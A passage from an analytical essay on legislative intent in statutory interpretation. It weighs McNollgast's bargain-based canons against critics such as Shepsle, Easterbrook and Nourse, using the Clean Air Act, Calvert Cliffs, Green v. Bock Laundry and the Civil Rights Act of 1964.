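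This evidence is limited because state governments took these positions after the Act passed and may have disagreed with their own senators. Moss answered that joining a lawsuit did not amount to supporting the 1976 bill, and that at least 17 governors had recently written to oppose a national rule. Still, the list shows that inferring a preference from a region is risky. McCubbins and colleagues themselves explain that a state that wants growth might accept federal limits because, without them, it has to compete for factories with neighbours that offer laxer rules.

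Pratt's ruling also did not require the ban on growth in clean areas that these members supposedly refused. He left "significant" deterioration undefined, and the rules that the EPA wrote in 1974 to carry out his decision restricted growth without forbidding it. They sorted clean areas into three classes. In the first, almost any decline in air quality counted as significant. The second allowed moderate growth, and the third allowed air quality to fall to the national limits. States could apply to move an area between classes.

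### From "finding" to "detailed statement"

McNollgast's favourable example is *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, which Judge Skelly Wright decided for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1971. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, obliges federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had limited the Act's effect on its work in four ways:

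- Its hearing boards did not have to consider environmental effects that nobody had raised.
- Nobody could raise effects other than radiation in a hearing announced before March 1971.
- If another agency had certified that a plant met that agency's standards, for example on water pollution, the boards could not examine the matter themselves.
- If the Commission had approved construction before the Act, it would not order environmental changes until the plant needed an operating licence.

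Wright rejected all four. McNollgast approve, mainly because the Senate had replaced the word "finding" in the bill with "detailed statement". Senator Henry Jackson of Washington had written the bill in the Interior Committee, and its first version required agencies to make an environmental "finding" at every stage. Muskie, whose committee handled water pollution, disagreed with Jackson about how this would affect the stricter requirements in a separate water quality bill. A finding is a conclusion, so Muskie may have feared that an agency would announce one and treat the matter as closed. A detailed statement sets out the effects for others to examine. The Senate made the change before it appointed its delegates to the conference committee, and it instructed them to keep the new wording.

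McNollgast count the amendment and the instruction as costly actions. Muskie and Jackson had also explained the compromise to each other on the Senate floor, which under the canons is better evidence than a speech by either man alone. Jackson later presented the conference agreement on the Senate's behalf, so he was accountable for the section-by-section explanation he put in the record. McNollgast read the deal to mean that other laws set a minimum and that agencies had to consider whether to go beyond it.

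That directly answers the Commission's third rule, about plants that another agency had certified, but has less to do with the other three. Wright answered the first with the Act's instruction to agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible". He answered the second by noting that Congress often delays a law's effect or exempts projects already under way, and had done neither here. On plants under construction, he relied partly on guidelines issued in 1971 by the Council on Environmental Quality, which was responsible for advising agencies on the Act. McNollgast do not object, though an agency's view after enactment is weak evidence of the bargain.

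Wright thought a judge in such a case should only check that the law's purpose supported its plain wording. He seems to have based most of his result on the text, so the case is a weak test of whether McNollgast's method improves on ordinary reading. It does show what good evidence of a bargain looks like: a dated change of wording, two named senators who had disagreed about it, and an instruction from the whole chamber. McNollgast offer no comparable evidence for the clean-air members of 1970.

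### What later events can show

The appeals court affirmed Pratt's ruling, and in 1973 the Supreme Court did too, by an equally divided vote, as Wright recounted in a later case about the EPA's rules. When the justices split evenly, the lower court's ruling stands, but the Court gives no reasons and sets no precedent. The split is therefore not evidence for or against Pratt's reading of the 1970 Act.

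The dispute then moved to Congress. In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast write that President Nixon and key senators supported measures in 1976 and 1977 to overturn the rule, and that House gatekeepers blocked the measures because they liked the rule. But Nixon had resigned in August 1974. Gerald Ford was president in 1976, and Jimmy Carter for nearly all of 1977. McNollgast's 1989 article had linked Nixon's administration to a repeal proposal that it dated to 1974, and had named Ford as a supporter of the 1976 attempt.

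The voting record is a more serious problem for their account. Moss proposed in 1976 to delete the bill's section on deterioration and have a commission study the question first. The Senate rejected this 63 to 31 (League of Conservation Voters, *Air Pollution II*, 1976), and the House rejected a similar amendment 199 to 156 (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 1142*, 1976). About two-thirds of the senators voting chose to keep the section, compared with 56% in the House, although McNollgast describe the House as the chamber that protected the rule.

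These two votes are hard to interpret because neither amendment would have repealed Pratt's rule. The EPA's 1974 regulations would have stayed in force during the study. Muskie argued that the Senate bill would limit the agency's power to tighten those regulations, so a senator who disliked the rule might have voted to keep the section as the lesser evil. The vote on a proposal by Senator William Scott of Virginia is more informative. Scott proposed that, while the study lasted, nothing in the Act should require or allow federal standards stricter than the national limits. This would in effect have suspended Pratt's rule, and the Senate rejected it by 74 to 17. It therefore seems unlikely that the Senate of 1976 wanted to end the rule but could not get the House to agree. Senators may have wanted something different in 1970.

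The 1976 bill died on the last day of the session. In 1977 Congress wrote a deterioration rule into the Act, and McCubbins and colleagues report that it differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 version. In *The politics of air pollution*, Navarro (1980) argues that much of the amended Act served the economic aims of a coalition of special interests. His argument fits McNollgast's explanation of why members from industrial districts liked the rule.

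From 1977 the rule had its own enacting coalition, so its legal force no longer depended on what Congress had meant in 1970. McCubbins and colleagues argue that if Congress had meant to prevent deterioration from the start, it would have accepted the ruling readily instead of arguing for five years. But members who agreed on the principle could still have argued for years about how much deterioration was "significant" and who should decide.

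McNollgast also warn against treating Congress's failure to overturn a ruling as approval of it. A bill to reverse a court needs the same consents as any other bill. If the House prefers the court's version to the original bargain, it can block the bill even when the Senate and the president want the bargain back. This argument is sound whether or not the House was the obstacle in 1976. It removes one reason for thinking that Pratt was right, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

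Congress did partly undo the effects of *Calvert Cliffs*. The Environmental Law Reporter (1973) describes a furor in Congress over the decision's effect on nuclear licensing, which subsided once a new law allowed faster environmental clearance for plants already built. McNollgast blame the Commission for overreacting to Wright's decision by halting new operating licences, and say that Congress was correcting this overreaction rather than Wright's reading of the Act. They may be right, but they also claim that later legislation supports their verdicts on both judges, even though Congress kept the rule of Pratt, who they say was wrong, and cut back the effects of the decision by Wright, who they say was right. If their explanations of these outcomes are correct, later legislation is poor evidence about either judge, and their verdicts must rest on the records of 1969 and 1970.

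## The objection that a coalition has no single intent

McNollgast's canons assume that an enacting coalition agreed on something a judge can find. Shepsle rejected that assumption in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). In *Lost in Translation*, Lupia and McCubbins quote his conclusion that legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" and then try to refute it.

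Shepsle accepted that individual members of Congress have intentions. But combining 535 intentions into one requires a voting rule, and because majority votes can cycle, there may be no option that Congress wanted most. Shepsle's own work with Weingast strengthens the objection, because if rules settle the result, it depends partly on those rules and not only on what members wanted.

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, had drawn the lesson for courts in 1983. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, quote the passage. A court could know every legislator's "complete table of preferences", Easterbrook argued, and still be unable to tell what the legislature would have done with a proposal it never considered. The three legislators choosing among a strong bill, a modest bill and no bill show why. Suppose each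 of them looks ahead to the second vote before casting the first:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bill against modest bill | Winner against no bill | The modest bill passes |
| Strong bill against no bill | Winner against modest bill | The strong bill passes |
| Modest bill against no bill | Winner against strong bill | Nothing passes |

The legislators want the same things in every row, so their preferences alone can't tell a judge what they would have done.

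Easterbrook later added an argument that doesn't depend on cycles. In *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation* (1994), he calls intent "fictive for a collective body" and says that compromises have no spirit for a judge to follow. Suppose a statute forbids a practice but gives its victims no right to sue. A judge might add that right to help enforce the ban. But some group may have let the ban pass only because enforcement would be weak.

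McNollgast would agree with most of this, since they also think that ardent supporters had to make concessions to win votes. They disagree with Easterbrook about what a judge should do when the text doesn't answer the question. He would have the judge turn to agencies, the common law or private decisions. He doubts that busy generalist judges can sort reliable records from unreliable ones, and he asks how anyone could disprove a claim about the mental states of dead legislators. He does let judges use the record for small clues, for example about whether "substantially all" of a pension fund's members means two-thirds or four-fifths.

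The Supreme Court has moved much closer to the sceptics' view. According to *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026), the Court rejects subjective legislative intent in other areas of law but, in cases about the right to bear arms, requires judges to ask why past legislatures restricted guns.

### Whether cycles rule out an agreement

Lupia and McCubbins replied to Shepsle in 2005 that Arrow's theorem proves much less than his argument needs. The theorem shows that any voting rule that meets Arrow's other conditions fails to produce a consistent group ranking for at least one combination of individual rankings, but not how often this happens. With three members and three options, for example, there are 216 combinations of strict rankings, and majority voting cycles in 12 of them, or about 6%. Real legislators' rankings are not random, and members who agree on what the main issue is may never produce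 a cycle.

This reply works less well for complicated bills, because when policy varies along several dimensions, one option rarely beats all others. Lupia and McCubbins argue that the models behind this result assume that legislators can hold another vote without time or effort and always know what each policy will do. Real legislators have little time and are often unsure what a change would bring, so they leave most laws alone. The political scientist William Riker had objected to Shepsle and Weingast that legislators choose their own rules, which could therefore be as unstable as any other choice. Limits on time and attention avoid Riker's objection because legislators don't choose them.

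That explains why a law lasts, but not what its supporters thought it meant, since a law can last because everyone is too busy to change it. McNollgast answers Shepsle more directly by comparing a coalition with unions and corporations, whose contracts have a meaning even though their members disagree. Arrow's theorem is about combining people's preferences, so it has no bearing on whether people with different preferences can understand a deal in the same way.

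The comparison with union contracts justifies looking for intent only where legislators made a deal. If Muskie and Jackson settled on the words "detailed statement" and explained to each other what the words would do, a judge can look for that understanding whether or not some other bill would have beaten theirs. But McNollgast also want the judge to ask what the coalition would have agreed to on a question it never discussed. Easterbrook's objection was about such questions, and the comparison doesn't answer it.

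Schwartz and colleagues offer a better answer by pointing out that agenda control makes a legislature easier to predict, because an observer need only work out what the person in control would do. In the table above, a judge who knew the order of the votes as well as the rankings would get every result right. But Congress has many gatekeepers, and on a question that nobody raised, the judge would have to guess which of them would have controlled it and what they would have wanted. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against bargains that a judge has to imagine than against bargains on record.

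Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, gives a different argument against comparing Congress to a corporation. He thinks Shepsle's explanation is too simple, but he agrees that Congress has no collective intention, because it lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation. The argument has some merit, since a company can authorise its chief negotiator to bind it by signing, but a floor manager's answer doesn't bind the House, which votes only on the bill. The penalties for lying give a judge a reason to believe the manager's account of the deal, though they don't make it a statement by the House. That may be enough for McNollgast, who want evidence of an agreement and don't need a spokesman with formal authority.

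### When the coalition contradicts itself or says nothing

Jorgensen and Shepsle accept for the sake of argument that bargains exist and ask what happens when the members of a coalition fail to reach one. In their example, two factions must combine to pass a clean-air law. The first wants approach A, unqualified protection of air quality. The second wants approach B, which lets very clean air get somewhat dirtier. They can write the law in five ways:

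- A alone
- B alone
- a compromise between A and B
- both A and B, in separate titles that may conflict
- neither, leaving the law silent

Each faction would rather have no bill than one containing only the other's approach, so a bill with only one approach can't pass. If the factions also can't agree on a compromise, they can still pass a bill by including both approaches or leaving both out.

Including both approaches in a law is a gamble on the courts. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare it to preferring an even chance of $100 to a certain $50. Suppose each faction values its own approach at 100, no bill at 30, a compromise at 20 and the other's approach at 0. Each ranks a compromise below no bill because its voters would treat any retreat as a betrayal. If each faction thinks it has an even chance in court, a law containing both approaches is worth 50 to each of them, so they pass it. A judge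 who then reads the two titles as a compromise imposes a deal that both factions had refused, and leaves each with 20, which is worse than if they had passed nothing.

Jorgensen and Shepsle conclude that contradictory titles are good evidence that the coalition's members disagreed. They would also have McNollgast drop the "fictitious decisionmaker", an imaginary person whose preferences the statute expresses, because no single person would deliberately contradict herself this way. Even a real compromise doesn't express one person's preferences. In the earlier example, a committee could get a $190,000 ceiling on damages past a median member whose ideal was $100,000, because nobody could amend its bill. It would be a mistake to fill a gap in that law by asking what someone whose ideal was $190,000 would want. No such person took part, and the median member accepted the figure only because the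 alternative was no damages at all.

A statute's silence is harder to interpret than a contradiction in its text. A law may be silent because nobody thought of the question, because settling it was not worth the time, or because the factions agreed to leave it out. McNollgast's comparison with incomplete contracts suits the first two cases. In the third, the coalition intended the gap, so a judge who fills it in the coalition's name is attributing to the coalition an intent it did not have.

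McNollgast concede in a footnote that a coalition may deliberately pass a vague law as a "policy lottery", and Jorgensen and Shepsle give this concession too little credit. Within whatever limits the coalition set, McNollgast leave judges and scholars to debate whether a court should strike the law down, defer to the agency or apply some principle of its own.

This is a large concession, because a judge can't use the method to decide who should win on any question the coalition gambled on. McNollgast also don't give her a test for telling a gamble from an oversight, though the legislative record may sometimes show which it was. Before passing the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress had seen wording for and against retroactivity and adopted neither, and two leading supporters of the bill openly disagreed about whether it applied to pending cases. This makes the Act's silence look much more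 like a gamble than an oversight.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a more doubtful case. Approaches A and B closely resemble the two sides' readings of that law, one based on its promise to "protect and enhance" air quality and the other on its later sections. If Congress put both in because its factions could not agree, it made no bargain on the point. Judge Pratt then could not have misread the bargain, as McNollgast say he did, and would have had what Jorgensen and Shepsle call "a free shot at policymaking". But the "protect and enhance" wording came from the 1967 Act, so Congress may simply have carried it over.

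After such a gamble, Jorgensen and Shepsle note, Congress can still pass a new law if it dislikes the judge's choice. Schwartz and colleagues model a Court that wants to move policy its own way without provoking such a law. The Court doesn't know how much Congress cares about the issue or how hard it would be for Congress to respond. Long debates and detailed reports take up scarce time, so the Court can treat them as signs that Congress cares and is able to respond. In this model, the effort Congress puts into legislative history matters more than the content.

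The signal works only if passing a corrective law takes more effort than creating the record; otherwise Congress would skip the record and wait to see what the Court did. Legislative history could therefore be useful to a court even where the coalition had agreed on nothing. But the Court in the model already knows which policy the pivotal member of Congress likes best and learns only how strongly she feels, so the model doesn't help a judge who is trying to find out what Congress wanted.

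### Who belonged to the coalition, and whom to believe

Jorgensen and Shepsle's other doubts concern how a judge would apply the canons. McNollgast exclude members who opposed "the legislation" at key points, but a bill changes on its way through Congress. Jorgensen and Shepsle ask whether "the legislation" means the bill as introduced, as reported by the committee, or as passed. They imagine a member who votes against an amendment, loses, and then votes for the amended bill. Her views on the amended part clearly should not count, but her views on the rest are harder to judge because she may have been speaking for a version she liked better.

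The exclusion rule has a worse problem if a judge applies it literally. Suppose a moderate votes against a bill in an early test vote, wins an exemption for small firms, and then casts the deciding vote for the bill. Because she opposed it in a key vote, the rule would put her outside the coalition, even though the bill needed her support to pass. The judge can avoid this by asking who supported each provision after its last important change. That seems to be in the spirit of McNollgast's canons, and it means the rule needs to be revised more than replaced.

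Votes can also mislead because members cast them strategically. An opponent of a bill might vote for an amendment extending it to pending cases in the hope that the president will then veto it. If the amendment passes and the president signs the bill anyway, a judge who assumes the vote was sincere will count the opponent as a supporter of retroactivity. His vote on final passage may reveal his opposition, unless the bill has become so popular that he votes for it too.

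Then there is the floor manager, whose answers McNollgast trust because a lie would damage his reputation. Jorgensen and Shepsle point out that reputation means least to someone about to retire or move to higher office. Suppose a lie about one clause is worth 10 to a manager, his good name is worth 4 a year, and he has an even chance of being caught and losing it. If he values each later year at 90% of the one before, honesty over *n* more years is worth:

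0.5 × 4 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This exceeds 10 only if he expects to stay for at least seven more years. A manager with six years left would lie.

A judge can't observe most of these quantities, and Jorgensen and Shepsle reasonably ask whether anyone can expect her to estimate them. She could still trust a manager less if he had announced his retirement. In McNollgast's example, a manager's answer should change her choice only if he is right more than two-thirds of the time, so trusting him a little less could make her ignore him.

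This objection makes the bargain harder to find, and in some cases the judge will have to give up, but it doesn't show that no bargain exists. Jorgensen and Shepsle say as much. They are impressed by the use of costly signals to weigh statements, and they accept that the canons support safe inferences in simple cases. But they doubt that the canons filter finely enough, because the remaining statements may still contradict one another.

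### The price of a title in an omnibus bill

An omnibus bill combines many policies so that enough members will vote for the whole. Court cases usually concern a single title of the bill. Congress rarely votes on a version of the bill without that title, so the record often shows only that a majority accepted the whole bill.

For example, three legislators might consider a bill with two titles. Title I builds flood walls and Title II subsidises dairy farms. The figures are each member's gain or loss compared with having no bill.

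| | Title I alone | Title II alone | Both titles | Both, with Title II doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member from the flood district | +10 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Member from the dairy district | −6 | +10 | +4 | +14 |
| Third member | −3 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Vote | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 |

Neither title could pass alone, but they pass together because the members from the flood and dairy districts trade votes, a practice called logrolling. Suppose a court later has to decide whether goat farms count as dairy farms, and that including them would double the effects of Title II. A judge who looked at the purpose of Title II, which was to help people who produce milk, might well include them. But the member from the flood district accepted a loss of 6 from Title II in exchange for her flood walls, and this reading would raise that loss to 12. If the bill had included goat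 farms, she would have voted against it, and no one would have received a subsidy.

Jorgensen and Shepsle therefore think it especially risky to extend a title to cases that nobody foresaw. They don't object to enforcing its plain meaning, because the majority knew that meaning when it voted for the package.

Refusing to extend a title has its own risk, which they don't discuss. If a narrow reading cut the effects of Title II in half, the member from the dairy district would gain only 5 from it and lose 6 on the flood walls, so she too would have voted no. On these figures the bill passes if Title II has between 0.6 and about 1.67 times its original effect. A judge who knew the figures could reject any reading outside that range but could not choose among the readings inside it. In practice a judge would have only the 2–1 vote, unless a member had said during the debate what her vote depended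 on. The omnibus objection therefore limits McNollgast's method, and the limit is severe where the record contains nothing about the separate titles.

A similar problem arises if a court strikes down a whole title. Without Title II, the member from the dairy district would be paying for flood walls and getting nothing in return. Congress can state in the bill whether the other titles should survive. If it doesn't, Jorgensen and Shepsle see no easy way for a judge to tell whether the titles were separate policies combined for convenience or parts of one trade.

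## Alternatives based on congressional rules and on communication

A judge who can't reconstruct a bargain may still learn something from how Congress produced the text. Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, proposes reading the legislative record according to Congress's own rules of procedure. Other scholars treat a statute as a message and study how its authors put their meaning into words. Schwartz and colleagues model when Congress has reason to explain itself. These approaches depend less than McNollgast's on what pivotal members wanted, but they all still rely on such members to some extent.

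### Reading the record by Congress's rules

Victoria Nourse, a law professor, wants judges to stop asking what Congress intended and to ask what it decided. Nobody looks for the joint intent of nine justices before following a Supreme Court ruling, she points out, and every lawyer can tell a majority opinion from a dissent. Legislators' intentions may conflict and change, but at certain points the rules close debate and the chamber settles on a text. She offers five principles for finding those decisions in the record:

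1. *Learn Congress's rules before reading the record.* For example, a conference committee may not change wording that both chambers have passed.
2. *Rank later decisions about the text above earlier ones.*
3. *Prefer evidence that is specific to the question and close to the decision on the text*, whatever kind of document it comes from.
4. *Find out who won and who lost.* A defeated opponent's account of a bill has no authority, though an opponent's concession may be useful.
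5. *Expect the rules to cause misunderstandings.* A text or a silence that puzzles a judge may be clear to a member who knows the procedure.

Later decisions outrank earlier ones because a bill can change at every stage, so an early report may explain words that are no longer there. Nourse compares relying on such a report to confusing the pleadings that open a lawsuit with the instructions the jury gets at the end. In *Steelworkers v. Weber*, for instance, she faults a dissenting justice for citing House debates that took place before the Senate added the key clause. The last changes are also often the ones that got the bill passed. Before the Senate votes to end debate, its leaders usually offer a substitute text to win the remaining votes they need. A judge should therefore start with the last decision and work backwards until she finds where the disputed words were added. If a clause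 did not change after the committee wrote it, the committee's report may still be the best evidence.

*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) illustrates the misunderstandings. The Supreme Court stopped a dam that threatened an endangered fish, although Congress had repeatedly funded the dam. The Court noted that nothing in the spending acts exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act. But both chambers' rules bar members from changing other laws in a spending bill, so the appropriations committees had stated their view in their reports instead. The Court considered the reports insufficient.

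### Green v. Bock Laundry

Nourse uses *Green v. Bock Laundry Machine Co.* (1989) to show what reading backwards can do. Green sued the maker of a machine used in a car wash, and the company wanted the jury to hear that he had a felony conviction. Rule 609 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, let a party use such convictions to attack a witness's credibility. For felonies that did not involve dishonesty, the judge first had to weigh the value of the evidence against the harm to "the defendant". Read literally, this protected a company being sued but not the person suing it.

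Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, reviewed the common law, legal treatises and decades of earlier proposals. He concluded that the protection did not extend to a civil plaintiff such as Green. Nourse thinks nearly all of this history was irrelevant, because the word "defendant" came from the conference committee, whose explanation of the rule is a page and a half long.

| Version | Convictions a party could use against a witness |
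|---|---|
| House bill | Crimes involving dishonesty or false statement |
| Senate bill | Those crimes, and any other felony |
| Conference text | Those crimes, and any other felony if its value as evidence outweighed the harm to "the defendant" |

Both chambers' bills applied to every witness in civil and criminal cases. Nourse argues that since the conferees had no power to change that, a member reading their text could resolve any doubt in favour of covering all witnesses. Green would then presumably have had the same protection as the company.

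William Eskridge, another law professor, suggested to Nourse that the conferees might have struck a different compromise, protecting criminal defendants and leaving everyone else under the old rule. She replies that few members would want to give accused criminals a benefit that they denied to ordinary litigants, and that the conferees had to start from the wording both chambers had passed.

Eskridge's suggestion seems stronger than Nourse allows. The chambers agreed about which witnesses the rule covered, but they disagreed about felonies that did not involve dishonesty, which were the only ones the weighing affected. The House would have excluded such convictions and the Senate would have admitted them, so the conferees were free to settle on something in between. One House member, Elizabeth Holtzman, also objected that the conferees had gone outside what the chambers had passed, which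 suggests that she saw the new wording as a real change. Nourse's principles also conflict here. The ban on changing agreed text favours "witness", but her preference for the latest decision favours "defendant". Her method helps the judge find the right page and a half quickly, but the judge still has to choose between two readings of it.

The usefulness of the ban on changing agreed text as a guide also depends on how well members follow it. Nourse accepts that conferees sometimes break the rule, but any member can object when they do. In 2005 two senators temporarily withdrew their signatures from a conference report because House members were trying to add unrelated material. Nourse wants judges to assume that Congress followed its rules even when it may not have.

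### Members' preferences in a method based on rules

Nourse reduces the reading even more for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A computer-generated summary of the Act's history fills 88 screens, but she finds the debate relevant to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) in two or three pages. In that case, the courts had to decide which ability tests the Act let employers use. After the Senate had voted to end debate, John Tower of Texas, who opposed the bill, proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests. Senator Jack Miller asked whether the existing text already allowed them, and the bill's lead sponsor, Hubert Humphrey, said that it did. The Senate rejected Tower's amendment, then accepted a narrower one that did not protect tests "used to discriminate".

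Nourse infers from this that Congress had refused to protect every test, so an agency could reasonably insist that tests relate to the job. A federal appeals court had relied instead on Tower's statements in support of his defeated amendment.

The bill's supporters had called Tower's first amendment unnecessary, and a vote against a redundant amendment would be weak evidence of what the law means. But one of them also warned that employers could discriminate while complying with the amendment, which supports her inference.

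She considers Miller a reliable source because he held back until the bill's sponsors had compromised. McNollgast trust pivotal members for much the same reason. She used the rules to find which pages to read, but she still needed to know something about the members' preferences to decide whom to believe.

Nourse thinks theorists have misjudged Congress in opposite directions. Those who rely on Arrow's theorem make it look incapable of a coherent choice, although its rules allow it to make one. Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn model a Congress that anticipates how courts will read its laws. She argues that their model, taken to its limit, implies "congressional omniscience". A Congress that foresaw every ruling would write perfectly clear statutes, and courts would have nothing to interpret.

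Neither criticism fits McNollgast well, since they attribute unclear laws to legislators' lack of time and information. Her better objection is that their method would require judges to learn too much about who belonged to the coalition and what its members wanted. Her own method requires judges to know fewer than a dozen congressional rules, which Congress publishes.

### A statute as a compressed message

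Boudreau, Lupia and colleagues borrow from the engineering theory of communication in *What Statutes Mean*. A sender compresses information into a signal, and a receiver expands the signal back into information. In a telephone call, for example, one device turns speech into an electrical signal and another turns it back. The receiver recovers the message only if her way of expanding the signal matches the sender's way of compressing the information. Someone who hears the word "duck" needs to know the circumstances to tell whether to look for a bird or bend down.

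In this account, legislators compress an agreed policy into a command that anyone in situation X must do Y. A judge deciding what X covers must expand the command, and she needs to know how legislators write laws to do that well. The account includes a criticism of the canon that every word in a statute adds something. A federal law on hazardous waste defines "disposal" with seven overlapping words, among them "dumping", "spilling" and "placing", and elsewhere refers to "disposal or placement". In 2001 an appeals judge who felt bound to give each word its own meaning complained that the canon led to "the shortest of logical cul-de-sacs". Legislators, like other people, often repeat themselves to make sure that others understand them. This is a good reason to distrust the canon, though it doesn't help a judge tell which words are repetition.

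Legislators mostly talk to one another, so Boudreau and colleagues want the judge to listen like a fly on the wall and believe only what the legislators themselves had reason to believe. They take their conditions for sincere speech from a formal model by Lupia and McCubbins, who also tested its logic in laboratory experiments. A listener can treat a speaker as sincere if any one of these holds:

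- The speaker and the listener want the same outcome.
- The speaker faces a large enough penalty for lying.
- Someone else is likely enough to check the statement.

They add costly effort as a fourth condition, but effort shows only how much a speaker cares, and he may care a great deal about misleading others.

McNollgast's case for trusting floor managers is stronger because colleagues can check their answers. Jorgensen and Shepsle had objected that a manager about to retire has little reputation left to protect. But even he gains little by lying if well-informed colleagues are likely to contradict him on the spot, although he may still be honestly mistaken.

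In practice, judges following this approach would rely mainly on what members of the majority party told each other, because that party controls the agenda and can punish its own members. They would heavily discount statements by the minority. This would have been a mistake with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because Everett Dirksen, who led the Republican minority in the Senate, negotiated the substitute text that let the Senate end debate. A judge who discounted his statements because of his party would miss one side of the compromise.

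### From actual intent to imputed intent

McCubbins, as part of McNollgast, and Rodriguez, in work with Weingast, had earlier helped to develop the search for the coalition's bargain. In 2005 they and Boudreau argued in *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance* that judges need not look for the legislature's actual intent. They recommend what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to make sense of what it does. A driver who sees a car signalling left concludes that it will turn left, although she can't know what the other driver is thinking and he may have switched the signal on by accident. People interpret juries, companies and markets in this way, and the three authors think judges can do the same with Congress.

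Imputing an intention to the legislature avoids Shepsle's objection, because the judge no longer needs 535 members to share one. But it also makes a judge's mistakes harder to show. McNollgast's bargain was a fact about the past, so evidence could show that a judge had it wrong. An imputed intention is harder to check because, while a turn signal has one conventional meaning, a rational legislature could have meant the Civil Rights Act of 1991 either to cover pending cases or to leave them out.

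*What Statutes Mean*, which appeared two years later, partly fills this gap by directing the judge to statements that legislators had reason to trust. It also returns to the language of what the legislature "intended". The authors therefore changed their justification more than their method, apart from the new emphasis on the majority party.

### When Congress has reason to explain itself

In the model by Schwartz and colleagues, the Supreme Court knows which policy Congress's pivotal member wants, but not how much Congress cares or how costly it would find a law reversing the Court. The two players move in this order:

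1. Congress learns how much it cares and roughly what a reversal would cost. It then passes either a vague law or a specific one. A detailed committee report or a long debate also counts as being specific.
2. The Court sets the policy.
3. Congress learns the exact cost of a reversal. It either pays to restore its ideal policy or accepts the ruling.

Put Congress's ideal policy at 0, and suppose that the Court wants a higher number. Congress loses *a* for each unit of distance from its ideal. A reversal costs *T*, plus or minus a random amount of up to *V*. If the Court knew the exact cost, it would choose *T*/*a*, the farthest point that Congress would tolerate. With the random part, it does best by choosing:

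x = (V + T) / 2a

The Court stays closer to Congress's ideal when it thinks Congress cares a lot or could easily reverse its decision. Every Congress would therefore like to give that impression, and a Congress that would find reversal hard gains even more from doing so. A specific law is informative only if such a Congress would lose more by producing it than it would gain.

In the numerical example, *a* is 0.8 or 1, *T* is 0.8 or 1, and *V* is 0.6. The four possible types of Congress are equally likely.

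| Type of Congress | Gain from a specific law | Cost of writing it | Law it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot, cheap reversal | 0.0935 | 0.090 | Specific |
| Cares less, cheap reversal | 0.0943 | 0.106 | Vague |
| Cares a lot, costly reversal | 0.1243 | 0.130 | Vague |
| Cares less, costly reversal | 0.1189 | 0.150 | Vague |

The Court sets the policy at 0.70 after a specific law and at about 0.88 after a vague one. Writing a specific law therefore cuts the chance that the Congress that writes it will have to reverse the Court from about 57% to 42%. The result is fragile. If writing a specific law lowered every type's payoff by 0.004 more, no Congress would write one. If it lowered payoffs by 0.006 less, a Congress that finds it hard to reverse the Court would start to write them too.

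More generally, the paper proves that either no Congress sends a signal, or every Congress that sends one cares a great deal or could easily reverse the Court. Its examples of the two kinds of law are the Clean Air Act of 1970, which left the EPA wide discretion, and the 1990 amendments, which contained more than 300 pages of specific rules.

The Court in this model tries to avoid reversal by the current Congress. If the membership has changed a great deal since the statute was enacted, the original record is of little use to the Court, and more recent committee work should take precedence. This advice is sensible for a court with that aim, but McNollgast would reject it because it gives no special weight to what the members who made the original bargain intended.

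### The same evidence under each approach

Suppose a bill requires employers to report injuries, and the committee majority writes in its report that the bill covers every employer. The Senate then replaces "employers" with "commercial employers". The floor manager tells an undecided senator that the new wording leaves out family farms. An opponent proposes an explicit exemption for family farms, and the Senate rejects it after the manager calls it unnecessary. A court must later decide whether the law covers a family farm. Where the work on an approach doesn't discuss a kind of evidence, the table applies that approach's general reasoning. In particular, Schwartz and his co-authors discuss failed attempts to update an old law, but not amendments that fail while a bill is passing.

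| Approach | Committee report | Floor answer | Rejected amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNollgast | Normally trusts it, but not on wording that the chamber later changed | Gives it high weight, because the undecided senator could rely on it when voting | Applied strictly, counts the vote as evidence that farms are covered, and ranks it above the manager's answer |
| Nourse | Sets it aside, because it came before the last change to the text | Gives it high weight, because it is specific and came after that change | Reads the debate to see what the Senate refused, and gives the opponent's account no authority |
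| Boudreau and colleagues | Trusts the committee if colleagues could check or punish it, but treats the report as explaining an earlier message | Trusts it if the manager risked a penalty or a contradiction | Looks at why majority-party members voted no, and discounts the sponsor if he was in the minority party |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Takes the effort behind it as a sign of how much Congress cares | Treats it as a weaker signal than the report, unless the debate was long | Counts the time spent on it as effort, and gives more weight to any recent attempt to add the exemption |

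## The votes that passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hotels and restaurants, in federally funded programmes and in employment, and gave the government new powers to desegregate schools. Judges on opposite sides of later cases have quoted from its long legislative record. *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2003) uses the Act as the main test of the bargaining approach that Weingast helped develop as part of McNollgast. Rodriguez and Weingast argue that conservative Republican senators decided whether the bill would pass, and that courts often ignore the changes that won over such pivotal members.

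### Why supporters describe the same bill differently

Rodriguez and Weingast derive a theory of legislative rhetoric from the concessions that ardent supporters make to win moderates' votes. Ardent supporters describe the law broadly and play down the concessions, partly because they hope to influence courts. Moderates talk about the concessions they won. The record of a successful bargain will therefore contain conflicting statements, which a reader can make sense of by knowing which camp each speaker belonged to. A judge who doesn't sort the speakers can find support for either a broad or a narrow reading, much as a guest in Judge Harold Leventhal's comparison looks over a crowded room and picks out his friends.

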